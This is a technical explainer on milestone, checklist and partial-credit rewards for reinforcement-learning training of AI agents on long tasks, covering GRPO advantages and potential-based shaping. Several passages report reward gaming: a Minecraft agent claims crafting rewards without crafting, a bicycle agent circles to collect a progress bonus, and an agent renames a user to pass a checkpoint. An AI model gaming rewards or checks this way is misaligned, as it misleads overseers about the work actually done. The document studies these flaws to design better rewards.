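# Milestone, partial-progress and checklist rewards for AI agents on long tasks

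## What is an intermediate reward, and why do long tasks seem to need one?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that led up to a high reward. An intermediate reward is a reward for getting part of the way through a task. An outcome reward comes once, at the end, and depends only on whether the whole task succeeded.

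The difference matters because developers now train language models as agents, which carry out a task by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, puts the length of such tasks at 10 to more than 100 steps. A single reward at the end of a hundred steps gives the model little to learn from.

### An exchange in a shop

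Suppose a customer of an online shop wants to exchange a delivered chair for a cheaper version. The agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement and submit the exchange. Tasks like this make up much of the retail part of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a well-known test for agents. The retail part uses a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and a language model plays the customer. The agent has fifteen tools, seven of which change the database. It must also follow the shop's rules, such as allowing exchanges only for orders that have already arrived.

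The policy is the rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has seen so far. Here the policy is a language model, which training alters. A turn is one action and the response to it. For example, the agent requests an order record and the database returns it. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first action to the last. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the same policy will produce different rollouts of the same task, some better than others.

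Yao and colleagues calculate the outcome reward by multiplying two yes-or-no checks, so it is either 0 or 1. One check is whether the final database matches the single correct one, and the other is whether the agent's messages to the customer contain the required information. An agent that finds the right customer, order and chair but enters the wrong item number gets 0, the same as an agent that greets the customer and gives up. Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 doesn't guarantee that the agent followed the rules, since it may have broken them by acting without the customer's confirmation and still left the database correct.

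Most of the work in an exchange doesn't change the database. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined rollouts on the retail tasks of a successor test, τ²-bench, and found that success took a chain of five to eight tool calls. In every successful rollout, the details in the final request came from earlier lookups, so the agent could not have skipped those lookups. But lookups don't change the database. In 98% of rollouts, a database comparison could register progress on only one turn, the final write.

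An intermediate reward gives credit for some of those earlier steps. A milestone is a checkable event or state that marks a completed subgoal, such as "the agent has retrieved the right order". If each of the four steps in the exchange adds 0.25 to the partial-progress score, a rollout that fails only at the last step scores 0.75. The reward is intermediate whether the agent receives it during the rollout or after it ends.

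### From reward to advantage

Training has to turn rewards into changes in the policy, and it does so through the advantage, which is how much better a rollout or an action did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the actions more likely in future, a negative one makes them less likely, and an advantage of zero does nothing. The method that most concerns long agent tasks is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Earlier practice trained a second large model to supply the baseline. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts of one task and uses the group's own average:

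A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

Here R_i is the reward of rollout i and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. With an outcome reward, every token (word or word fragment) that the model wrote in the rollout receives the same advantage A_i.

If one of eight attempts at the exchange succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. The policy moves towards the success, as intended. But all seven failures get the same −0.38, whether the agent got one item number wrong or gave up at once. In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about training on long computing tasks, that the update treats a near miss the same as no progress.

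Credit assignment means deciding which actions in a rollout deserve credit or blame for its result, and GRPO with an outcome reward barely does this. When the wrong item number makes a rollout fail, GRPO penalizes the correct customer lookup too. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured the effect in a text game about household chores. Between 39% and 47% of rollouts reached at least one milestone but failed the task and scored zero. At the worst point in training, over 40% of actions taken in identical situations had a positive advantage in one rollout and a negative one in another.

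Some of that contradiction comes from random sampling. Over enough rollouts, the signs average out and a good lookup should be favored overall. But collecting enough rollouts takes a lot of compute when each one is long. In the software tasks used for training in *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one model's rollouts averaged 83.7 turns.

### When every rollout fails

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes the numerator 0 for each rollout. Every action then has an advantage of 0, and the reward doesn't change the policy. Hou and colleagues call this an all-fail group. A group in which every rollout succeeds has the same problem, but it matters less because the policy can already do the task.

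If the policy succeeds with probability p and the rollouts are independent, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts and a 1% success rate, that is 0.99^8, or about 92%. At a 5% success rate, it is about 66%.

Suppose this same policy, which completes one exchange in a hundred, retrieves the right order 30% of the time. All eight rollouts in a group miss that milestone about 5.8% of the time (0.7^8), and all eight reach it less than 0.01% of the time (0.3^8), so about 6% of groups are uniform. Rewarding the milestone therefore raises the share of groups whose rollouts earn different rewards from about 8% to about 94%.

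This arithmetic is the main case for intermediate rewards, but it assumes that the policy reaches the milestone 30% of the time on every task. If the rate is 55% on half the tasks and 5% on the other half, the average is still 30%, but about 34% of groups are uniform. A milestone that the policy always or never reaches distinguishes rollouts no better than the outcome reward does.

Measured figures for real training runs are lower than 92% but still substantial. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that about 40% of rollouts in its agent training had zero advantage, and that these rollouts also weaken the effect of the others because the update is averaged over the whole batch. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), a paper on tool-using agents, 38% of training tasks showed no variation in reward until the reward included partial credit. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation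 (r = −0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model will fail more often whatever the cause.

Training on long tasks needs some rollouts of the same task to earn different rewards, and partial credit is one way to get that difference. Trainers can also drop groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward and sample other tasks. This wastes little compute when such groups are rare, but Hu and colleagues object that on long tasks it discards most of the batch. Hou and colleagues keep the outcome reward and have a stronger model propose a short correction partway through a failed rollout, which the policy being trained then finishes. This beat plain GRPO by 2.8 to 9.8 percentage points in their four comparisons.

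When all four exchanges in a group fail but earn partial credit of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, their advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If each milestone were worth a thousandth of a point instead of a quarter, the advantages would be practically the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Even a small bonus for progress can therefore have a large effect in groups where nothing else varies.

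Hu and colleagues give a real example of such a group. Their agent made eight attempts to build a clean data warehouse from messy retail records, and all eight received an outcome reward of zero. Two attempts submitted an incomplete warehouse, five hit the limit on text length, and one built the whole warehouse correctly but never submitted it.

### What to score, who scores it, and where the reward goes

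Discussions of "dense" or "process" rewards often run together three decisions that a designer can make separately.

One choice in designing an intermediate reward is what to score. The candidates include subgoals reached, software tests passed, items met on a checklist (a set of yes-or-no criteria) and an estimate of how far along the task is. This choice can change the score enormously. Hou and colleagues describe an agent that tried to repair a bug in a software library. Its code passed 471 tests of the library's existing behaviour and one of the two tests for the bug itself. The outcome reward was 0, but the repair would score 99.8% if every test counted and 50% if only the two tests for the bug did.

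Intermediate rewards may be scored by a program, an LLM judge, or a model trained for the purpose. Hu and colleagues use a program that compares the agent's files with a hidden correct version after each turn. In the shop, a few lines of code could confirm that the agent had opened the right order. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the record and decides whether a criterion holds, for example whether the agent explained the price difference clearly. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO in which a trained reward model scores each step of a mathematical solution. A program gives the same answer every time, but someone has to be able to write the condition as code. Judges and trained models can assess criteria that are hard to code, but they make mistakes.

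Finally, the reward can apply to the whole rollout, to a turn, or to particular tokens. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, attach each turn's reward to the last token of that turn. In the step-by-step variant in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for all steps that end at or after it, so an early step shares in the credit for what followed. Placement matters even when the scoring stays the same. The agent improved on average when Zhou and colleagues spread the credit from a single progress score over every turn, but it ended slightly below where it began when they concentrated that credit on the turns where progress had registered.

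### A denser signal may point the wrong way

More frequent reward gives the policy more to optimize, but optimizing it may not lead to completing the task. *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, adds 0.1 for each tool call that executes successfully and subtracts 0.1 for each that fails. In its worked example, four failed rollouts all score 0 under the outcome reward, but with these additions they might score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. Training then favours the rollout with the most successful calls, which may not be the one closest to completing the exchange. For example, under the rule as stated, an agent gains 0.5 by successfully opening five orders that nobody asked about.

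Designers anticipate such problems. *Bench2Robust* limits partial credit to 0.3, counts only actions that match the required ones, and cuts the reward to zero if the agent makes the same call four or more times. But even a well-chosen milestone can reinforce mistakes when the reward applies to the whole rollout. The failed exchange that scored 0.75 had the highest advantage in its group, so training reinforces everything in it, including the wrong item number. Under certain conditions, an added reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but Hu and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge that their progress reward alters the objective.

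Researchers saw both the promise and the problem of intermediate rewards in the video game Minecraft, before language-model agents were common. To obtain a diamond, a player must gather wood, craft tools, mine stone and smelt iron, with each step depending on earlier ones. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An agent rewarded only for the diamond would almost never receive a reward. The standard version of the task, which *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) describes, therefore rewards 12 milestones ending in the diamond, each only once per episode. Without that limit, an agent could accumulate a large reward just by chopping wood.

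Milestone rewards were not enough by themselves. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. A policy that started from random settings earned almost no reward and never learned to reliably collect even logs, an early item. A policy that had first learned to imitate videos of human players, with extra practice on the early game, found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and made the pickaxe in 2.5%. The learning algorithm mattered too. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent trained with the Dreamer algorithm discovered diamonds, while several strong competitors on the same task got no further than an iron pickaxe.

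One of the VPT agents also shows how a milestone reward can go wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that it learned to collect the reward for crafting items without making them, which left it without the tools that later steps required. How much harm this did is less clear. *AI Finds A Way* says that the agent without the extra early-game practice failed before it could make even a basic pickaxe, and that the researchers blamed the false crafting. The 2022 paper reports that this agent mined iron ore and built furnaces, but failed to smelt iron because the pretrained policy was too unlikely to try smelting.

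## Where do milestones come from?

Someone had to choose the four milestones in the shop exchange, even though they look obvious. A bad choice trains the wrong behaviour. Designers take milestones from changes in the environment, checkpoints that people write, reference lists of correct actions, a language model's breakdown of the task, or states that successful rollouts share. These sources require anywhere from almost no work to thousands of hours, and each can fail.

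### What makes a milestone sound

A sound milestone is necessary, or at least useful, on every good route to the goal. A program or a judge can check whether the agent has reached it, and the agent cannot collect the reward again by undoing the milestone and repeating it. An agent that solves the task in another valid way loses nothing by missing it.

Suppose the customer's first message includes the order number. The agent can then retrieve the order directly and identify the customer from the order record. If the first milestone is a call to the customer-lookup tool, an agent that skips the call can score at most 0.75, while one that makes it unnecessarily can score 1. The call is needed if the shop's rules require the agent to verify who is asking. Otherwise, the designer can reword the milestone as "the agent has identified the customer", which both routes satisfy.

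Retrieving the order is a better milestone. Every good solution includes this step, because the agent needs the record to learn which chair the customer bought and whether it has arrived. A few lines of code can detect the step in the log of tool calls. The agent can't undo a lookup but can repeat it, so the milestone should give a reward only the first time the agent retrieves the right order.

Finding the replacement is just as necessary but harder to check. The log may show that the agent received a list of every version of the chair, but the first evidence that it identified the right one is the exchange request itself. If several cheaper versions would satisfy the customer, checking for one item number also penalizes an agent for choosing another valid one.

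If a milestone only checks that the agent submitted an exchange, the agent is rewarded even when it orders the wrong chair, which may be worse for the customer than no exchange. Checking the resulting database avoids this, but then the milestone is nearly the same as the outcome reward.

### Changes in the environment

The cheapest source is the set of checks that already decides whether the task succeeded. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, rerun these checks after every turn. If Φ_t is the share of checks that pass after turn t, the reward for that turn is

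r_t = c(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

with c set to 0.5 in their experiments. In their example, a user wants the wake-up alarm moved earlier and two other alarms switched off. If each change has one check, an agent that makes two of the three changes earns about 0.33 in progress rewards, while its outcome reward is 0. An agent that only reads the list of alarms earns nothing. Switching an alarm back on costs as much as switching it off earned, so an agent gains nothing by going back and forth.

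On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the smallest of three models completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks with this method, compared with 66.3% with GRPO and an outcome reward. The method's lead over the best method that used only outcomes shrank from 4.1 percentage points with the smallest model to 0.2 with the largest.

The method needs no labels, only an environment where trainers can run the checks partway through a task. Its weakness is that lookups don't change the database, so if the only check on the exchange compares databases, progress stays at zero until the final write. Ma and colleagues credit each turn with all the progress from that turn onward, so the lookups also get credit when the exchange succeeds. But if all eight attempts enter a wrong item number, every turn still gets zero.

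Designers can add checks on the agent's actions. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test for customer-service agents, uses six kinds of check: expected actions, their arguments, their order, the content of replies, the target state, and anything forbidden. An expected-action check can detect a lookup, but it also makes that lookup a requirement.

An agent can also lose progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives agents three hours per task and runs its checks every 30 minutes, which can reveal when an agent overwrites correct work. The repeated checks can also reveal faults in the test, such as hidden grading data leaking from one phase into the next.

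### Checkpoints written by people

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, set an early pattern for scoring partial progress. They labelled subgoals by hand for many of the tasks in nine environments. For "clean an egg and put it in microwave", the subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. With K subgoals, the progress rate after turn t is

r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) Σ_k f(s_i, g_k)

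where f is 1 if state s_i matches subgoal g_k and 0 otherwise. Because the formula keeps the highest value so far, an agent can't earn a subgoal twice, but it also keeps the credit for work it later ruins. *AgentQuest* (2024), a similar framework from the same year, allows progress to fall on some tasks. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) extends AgentBoard's measure to conversations with a user, with an LLM judge to check the subgoals.

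The progress rate showed a clearer difference between models with similar success rates. Llama2-13b completed 2.1% of tasks and Mistral-7b 3.9%, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. Progress rates also correlated above 0.95 with human ratings on every task rated, although the raters were four of the paper's authors.

Tasks with more than one valid solution were a problem for milestones from the start. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, an agent could vaporize a liquid with a stove or a blast furnace. AgentBoard changed the task to "vaporize liquid with a stove" so that one set of subgoals would fit. It made such edits to 40% of the ScienceWorld examples, though to less than 5% of the whole benchmark. Restricting tasks this way is reasonable in a test, but a shop can't control whether its customers give their order numbers. AgentBoard also had to replace ScienceWorld's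 own subgoals, which gave as little as one point out of 100 for necessary steps such as getting to the room with the orange juice.

Writing checkpoints for realistic work takes a lot of time. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built 175 tasks in a simulated software company. It took 20 people about 3,000 hours, or roughly 17 hours per task. Each checkpoint carries points, and the score is

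S = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full

where S_full is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that passes three of four equal checkpoints therefore scores 0.375, not 0.75. The best model completed 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3%.

One agent in these tests couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to question, so it renamed another user to match. A checkpoint that tested only for a message to someone of that name would have given it credit. Much of the work on *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long desktop tasks with an average of 27.25 checkpoints each, went into catching such loopholes. A coding agent writes tests for the scoring, two people do the task themselves, and several strong AI agents attempt it. Reviewers look for credit that an agent could get without doing what the user wanted, and for good solutions that the checks would mark down.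 If a user wants the shortest walking route and the program checks only the waypoints, a driving route would pass. The score depends on the final state, not the order of the steps. The best agent completed 20.6% of tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%.

Partial scores also depend on how the designer combines the checkpoints. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web research, reports the score in three ways. If an agent gets both steps of one checkpoint right and four of the eight steps of another, it has completed 50% of the checkpoints and 60% of the steps, and its average across the two checkpoints is 75%. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) instead gives each checkpoint a weight, so the designer must also judge how much each one should count. Some benchmarks give no partial credit unless the output meets basic requirements. Snorkel AI's *Milestone-Based Evaluation and Training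 for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) describes one, Agents' Last Exam, in which work that lacks a required file scores zero, however good the rest is.

### Reference lists of actions

If a task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, a program can score how much of it the agent reproduces. This takes little work when the system that generated the task also produced the sequence. However, an agent that does the task in a different but equally good way may lose points.

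*PEARL* (2026) takes the strictest approach, comparing the agent's plan with the reference position by position. If an agent plans to read the shop's exchange policy before the four reference steps, each of those steps comes one place too late and nothing in the plan matches. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) requires only that a step come after the steps it depends on, so independent lookups can come in either order. *ParaAgent* (2026) matches tools by name alone, which allows almost any route but gives an agent the same credit for opening the wrong customer's order as for opening the right one. The paper acknowledges that this measures neither how precise the calls are nor whether the task is completed.

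Even correct calls can differ in their arguments. *EnvFactory* (2026) gives the example of a limit on the number of results. It combines the match to the reference with a comparison of the final database, which reduces the penalty for a valid alternative but doesn't remove it. *TIER* (2026) uses no reference sequence. Part of its reward depends on whether the calls have valid syntax, use real tools with suitable parameters, and run. These tests don't penalize an unusual route, but a well-formed request for the wrong customer order also passes them.

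### Subgoals from a language model

A language model can break almost any task into subgoals for very little money. Ma, Zhang and colleagues judged when they built AgentBoard in 2024 that models couldn't yet do this accurately. Models have improved greatly since then, but they can still miss valid ways to complete a task. In *OSWorld 2.0*, tasks proposed by a language model tended to have unrealistic files, shallow workflows and designs that overlooked other valid solutions, and the team used them only as a source of ideas.

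Snorkel AI defines a subgoal as an objective for the agent to pursue. Models write subgoals easily, but a subgoal becomes a milestone only when someone adds a way to check it, either a program or a checklist for an LLM judge.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) has an agent do the work before it writes the checks. The agent explores a real software environment, plans an overall goal and splits it into segments. For each segment, it writes the instruction, carries it out, and then writes a reference solution and checks based on what the software did. Each segment has a key step where the usual approach goes wrong in that environment. The agent writes the checks so that they fail before the segment begins and also fail if the reference solution runs without the key step. The checks test whether the software works rather than whether a particular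 command was used, so other correct solutions can pass. The final checks also retest earlier segments, in case the agent being tested has broken something.

The result was 105 tasks, and none of the six models could pass half of them. Still, the only firm condition for accepting a task is that the reference solution passes every segment from a fresh start. The two conditions about failing checks are only instructions to the writing agent, so a task that breaks them can be accepted.

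### States that successful rollouts share

Trainers can also draw milestones from the agent's own successful attempts. This requires no annotation, but the agent must have succeeded a few times first. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), for instance, matches descriptions of an agent's actions to milestones drawn from such attempts.

*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extracts milestones afresh from each group of rollouts. It merges eight rollouts of a task into one graph, with a node for each distinct state and an arrow for each observed move between states. It builds on GraphGPO, which gives an action more credit the fewer steps its resulting state is from success. But in WebShop, a simulated online store, GraphGPO gave both actions equal credit in 72.7% of the pairs of actions that agents took from the same state.

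MileGPO first collects candidates. Any state that a successful rollout passes through on the way to the end can be a milestone. With the weights that Qian and colleagues used, its score is

S(v) = max(p(v) − p, 0) + m(v) + 0.25 C(v)

Here p(v) is the success rate of the rollouts that visit state v, p is the success rate of the whole group, m(v) is the share of successful rollouts that visit v, and C(v) measures how well connected v is in the graph. Suppose four of eight exchanges succeed, and the agent opens the right order in those four and in one that fails. Then p(v) is 0.8, p is 0.5 and m(v) is 1, so opening the right order scores 1.3 before the connection term is included. On the same basis, a customer lookup completed in all eight scores 1, even though it doesn't distinguish successful rollouts from failed ones.

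A trap is a state that appears only in failed rollouts and recurs, either across several of them or within a single one. The wrong customer's record, for example, might be a trap. A trap's score rises with the excess failure rate of the rollouts that visit it and with how often they return to it.

The method then weights each candidate by its score divided by the highest score of its kind for the task. A milestone's value falls by a factor of five with each step away from it. An agent that moves from one step away onto the top-scoring milestone raises the value of its position from 0.2 to 1 and gets credit in proportion to the rise. Moving towards a trap reduces the credit, but with a quarter of the weight given to milestones. Moving away from a milestone isn't penalized, so an agent that leaves and returns gets credit for arriving twice. This does limited harm because MileGPO compares each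 action with others from the same state rather than adding up the credits over the rollout.

Finally, the method compares the different moves agents make from the same point. Of the five agents that opened the right order, suppose three look up other versions of the chair and all succeed, while two ask the customer for more details and one succeeds. The success rate is 1 for the lookup and 0.5 for asking, so the lookup's margin is +0.5. MileGPO raises a milestone's score if the moves leading to it have positive margins or bring the agent closer to success. If a milestone lacks enough local support, MileGPO cuts its score to zero in the household text game ALFWorld and by half in WebShop.

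Qian and colleagues trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model in both environments. They compared MileGPO with GraphGPO and with GiGPO, which compares actions from identical states but has no graph. They also removed parts of MileGPO to see what each contributed.

| Method | ALFWorld success, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| GraphGPO | 91.5% | 74.8% |
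| MileGPO, equally weighted candidates | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| MileGPO, weighted candidates | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| MileGPO, complete | 94.6% | 78.6% |

When all candidate milestones were weighted equally, MileGPO performed worse than GraphGPO, which uses no milestones. Weighting them by reliability was enough to beat GraphGPO on WebShop, but on ALFWorld only the full method did. The WebShop lead is doubtful because Qian and colleagues got 74.8% when they reran GraphGPO, while the GraphGPO paper reports 78.65%, slightly above MileGPO's score. Qian and colleagues also used a single training seed, so their repeated trials varied only the testing.

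When every rollout in a group fails, MileGPO can find traps but no milestones, because there are no successful states to mine.

### Signs of success and causes of success

An event can predict success without causing it. Suppose some simulated customers give their order number at once and others need coaxing. Agents may thank the helpful customers more often, and will also complete more exchanges for them. Thanking the customer then predicts success, but an agent that learned to thank everybody would complete no more exchanges than before. An event causes success if making it happen, with everything before it unchanged, raises the chance of success.

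Comparing branches from the same state removes some of these false leads. But the agents may still differ in what they do next, and with eight rollouts a branch may include only one attempt. Qian and colleagues say their branch score "is not a causal-effect estimate".

Qian and colleagues illustrate the weighting with an example that shows the problem. Two agents have to buy a green shirt in a youth fit for under $40. One includes the price limit in its search and succeeds. The other searches between $40 and $50 and fails. GraphGPO gives the two searches equal credit, while MileGPO's weighted milestones give the first more credit, which Qian and colleagues say is because it kept the price limit. But both searches returned the same $16.99 shirt, and both agents opened it. The first agent selected the youth fit before buying the shirt and the second didn't, which looks like the real cause of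 the failure.

They also found that weighted milestones broke such ties in favour of the action from the successful rollout in 26.5% of 569 cases, compared with 17.0% for equally weighted ones. But this measures agreement with the outcome, so the shirt search counts as correct.

To find out whether an action helps, a trainer would have to return the environment to the same state, finish the task many times with the action and many times without it, and compare the results. On long tasks, these extra rollouts take a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues use a version of this test that takes less compute, in which they delete the key step from a reference solution. If the checks pass with the step and fail without it, that solution needs the step, though another solution may not.

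## When does an added reward leave the best policy unchanged?

Even a well-chosen milestone reward can make a worse policy score higher than a better one, because training maximizes the sum of the task reward and the milestone reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a form of added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged.

The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, for how promising it is. For a language-model agent, the state includes everything it has seen and done so far. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

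F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged for any Φ, even a badly wrong one.

In the shop exchange, Φ could start at 0 and rise by 0.25 when the agent finds the customer, again when it retrieves the order, and again when it finds the replacement chair. The agent gains reward at each milestone but loses reward whenever it moves to a less promising state.

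An agent can collect a progress bonus repeatedly if it loses nothing by moving back. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theorem, quotes two researchers on a well-known example. They rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen gives a smaller example in which each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for each forward step, a step forward and a step back earn a total of 3 − 2 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each forward step, stepping back loses the 3 again, and the two steps total −2, the same as with no bonus.

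### Why the added rewards cancel

The proof adds up F over a rollout of T steps:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), for t from 0 to T − 1

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives in the state and a minus sign when it leaves. These pairs cancel, which is called telescoping. If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s_0) remains, and the agent's actions can't affect it because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen notes that, for the same reason, a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

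Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1 and back. The agent earns an added reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 on the first step and 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 on the second. The second reward is worth −0.9 after discounting, so the total for the loop is 0.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a loop that starts at potential 1, drops to 0 and returns earns a shaping reward of −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19. Staying put for two steps also earns −0.19, so the detour makes no difference. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. Single steps in a loop can earn a positive reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

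The theorem also has a converse. Apart from multiplying the task's reward by a positive constant, any change that isn't potential-based will make a worse policy optimal in some task, though it may do no harm in the task at hand. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that in any non-trivial environment, some harmless added rewards don't have the potential-based form. But a designer needs to know something about the task to use them.

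### How a one-time bonus changes the ranking

Suppose an agent can handle exchanges in two ways. Route A always reaches a milestone, such as a call to the customer-lookup tool, but succeeds only 30% of the time because it often runs out of turns. Route B skips the milestone and succeeds 60% of the time. With an outcome reward of 1 for success, the average reward is 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B.

Adding a bonus b for the milestone makes route A worth 0.3 + b, so any bonus above 0.3 makes it the better choice, although it succeeds half as often. Giving the bonus only once per rollout, as in the Minecraft task, doesn't prevent this reversal.

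Suppose the added reward comes from a potential Φ instead, where Φ is b from the milestone until the rollout ends and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the agent on route A gains b at the milestone and loses b at the end, whether or not the exchange succeeded, so route A is worth 0.3 again.

A one-time bonus of 0.1 would also have left B ahead. But the designer would have needed the two success rates to know that 0.1 was safe, and these are usually unknown before training.

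### What the agent keeps at the end

Most agent tasks end, so the term γ^T Φ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero. Shaping can change the best policy in such tasks because the agent can influence which state it finishes in, according to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with the standard solution of setting the potential to zero in every terminal state. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same rule when a time limit cuts a rollout short.

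This means that an agent that fails loses all its added reward on the last step. If it reaches a potential of 0.75 and then submits the wrong item number, it loses 0.75 and ends with a total of zero, the same as an agent that made no progress.

The theorem doesn't cover the usual forms of partial credit, because they let the agent keep the reward it has earned. For example, Ma, Zhu and colleagues use the progress reward c(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}). This is a difference of potentials, but the accumulated reward isn't subtracted at the end, so the agent keeps c(Φ_T − Φ_0).

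A final score that gives partial credit, such as a test pass rate or a checklist score, can also change which policy ranks best. Suppose one policy always passes nine of ten software tests, while another passes all ten half the time and six the rest of the time. Their average pass rates are 90% and 80%, so a reward equal to the pass rate favours the first policy, even though it never completes the task and the second does half the time.

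If some policy always succeeds and also meets every item on the checklist, it remains optimal after the checklist reward is added, because it gets the highest possible score on both. But training mostly compares imperfect policies, and the added reward can change their order. And if the policy that always succeeds skips a milestone, a big enough bonus can make a less reliable policy score higher. For example, if success is worth 1, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and always collects a bonus of 0.2 is worth 1.1, more than certain success without the bonus.

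A bonus paid only for successful attempts looks safer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, train models on mathematics and science problems with

r = r_v (1 − α + αq)

Here r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is a trained model's score, from 0 to 1, for the quality of the reasoning, and α is 0.2. A correct answer therefore earns between 0.8 and 1. Zhang and colleagues state as a theorem that this reward preserves the set of optimal policies, and they derive the bonus by telescoping a potential.

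The theorem doesn't apply here because the potential isn't zero at the final answer. Summing the added rewards leaves γ^T times the quality score of the finished response, which varies from one correct response to another. Two policies that are always correct rank equally under the outcome reward, but the one with higher quality scores ranks higher under the new reward.

If a policy can always be correct, the best policy under the new reward is still always correct. Among less capable policies, a less accurate one can earn more than a more accurate one. A policy that is right 90% of the time with a quality score of q = 0.1 earns 0.738 on average, while one that is right 80% of the time with q = 0.9 earns 0.784. The bonus may still be worth having. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on mathematics tests was 44.0% after training on correctness alone and 46.0% with the quality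 score added.

| Added reward | Total added over a rollout, with γ = 1 | Always preserves the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based, zero at the end | −Φ(s_0) | Yes |
| One-time milestone bonus b | b if the agent reaches the milestone | No |
| Change in the share of checks passed | c(Φ_T − Φ_0) | No |
| Final pass rate or checklist score, with weight w | w × score | No |
| Quality bonus for successful attempts only | Depends on which successful attempt | No |

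### Potentials that depend on more than the current state

A potential can count milestones even if the environment keeps no record of them. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on the history of states, since the same terms still cancel. Ng and colleagues had already tried a simple case. Their agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. As Klassen describes it, the potential was

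Φ(s) = −t (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t. A finite-state machine that tracks the subgoals can supply such a potential too.

When a potential depends on the action, it shifts each action's value by a different amount, so it can change which action looks best. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent has to correct for this shift whenever it chooses an action.

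The potential may also change over time. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the added reward is

F_t = γΦ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t)

The potential added when the agent enters a state must equal the potential subtracted when it leaves. If the potential is also zero at the end, the sum of the added rewards telescopes to −Φ_0(s_0).

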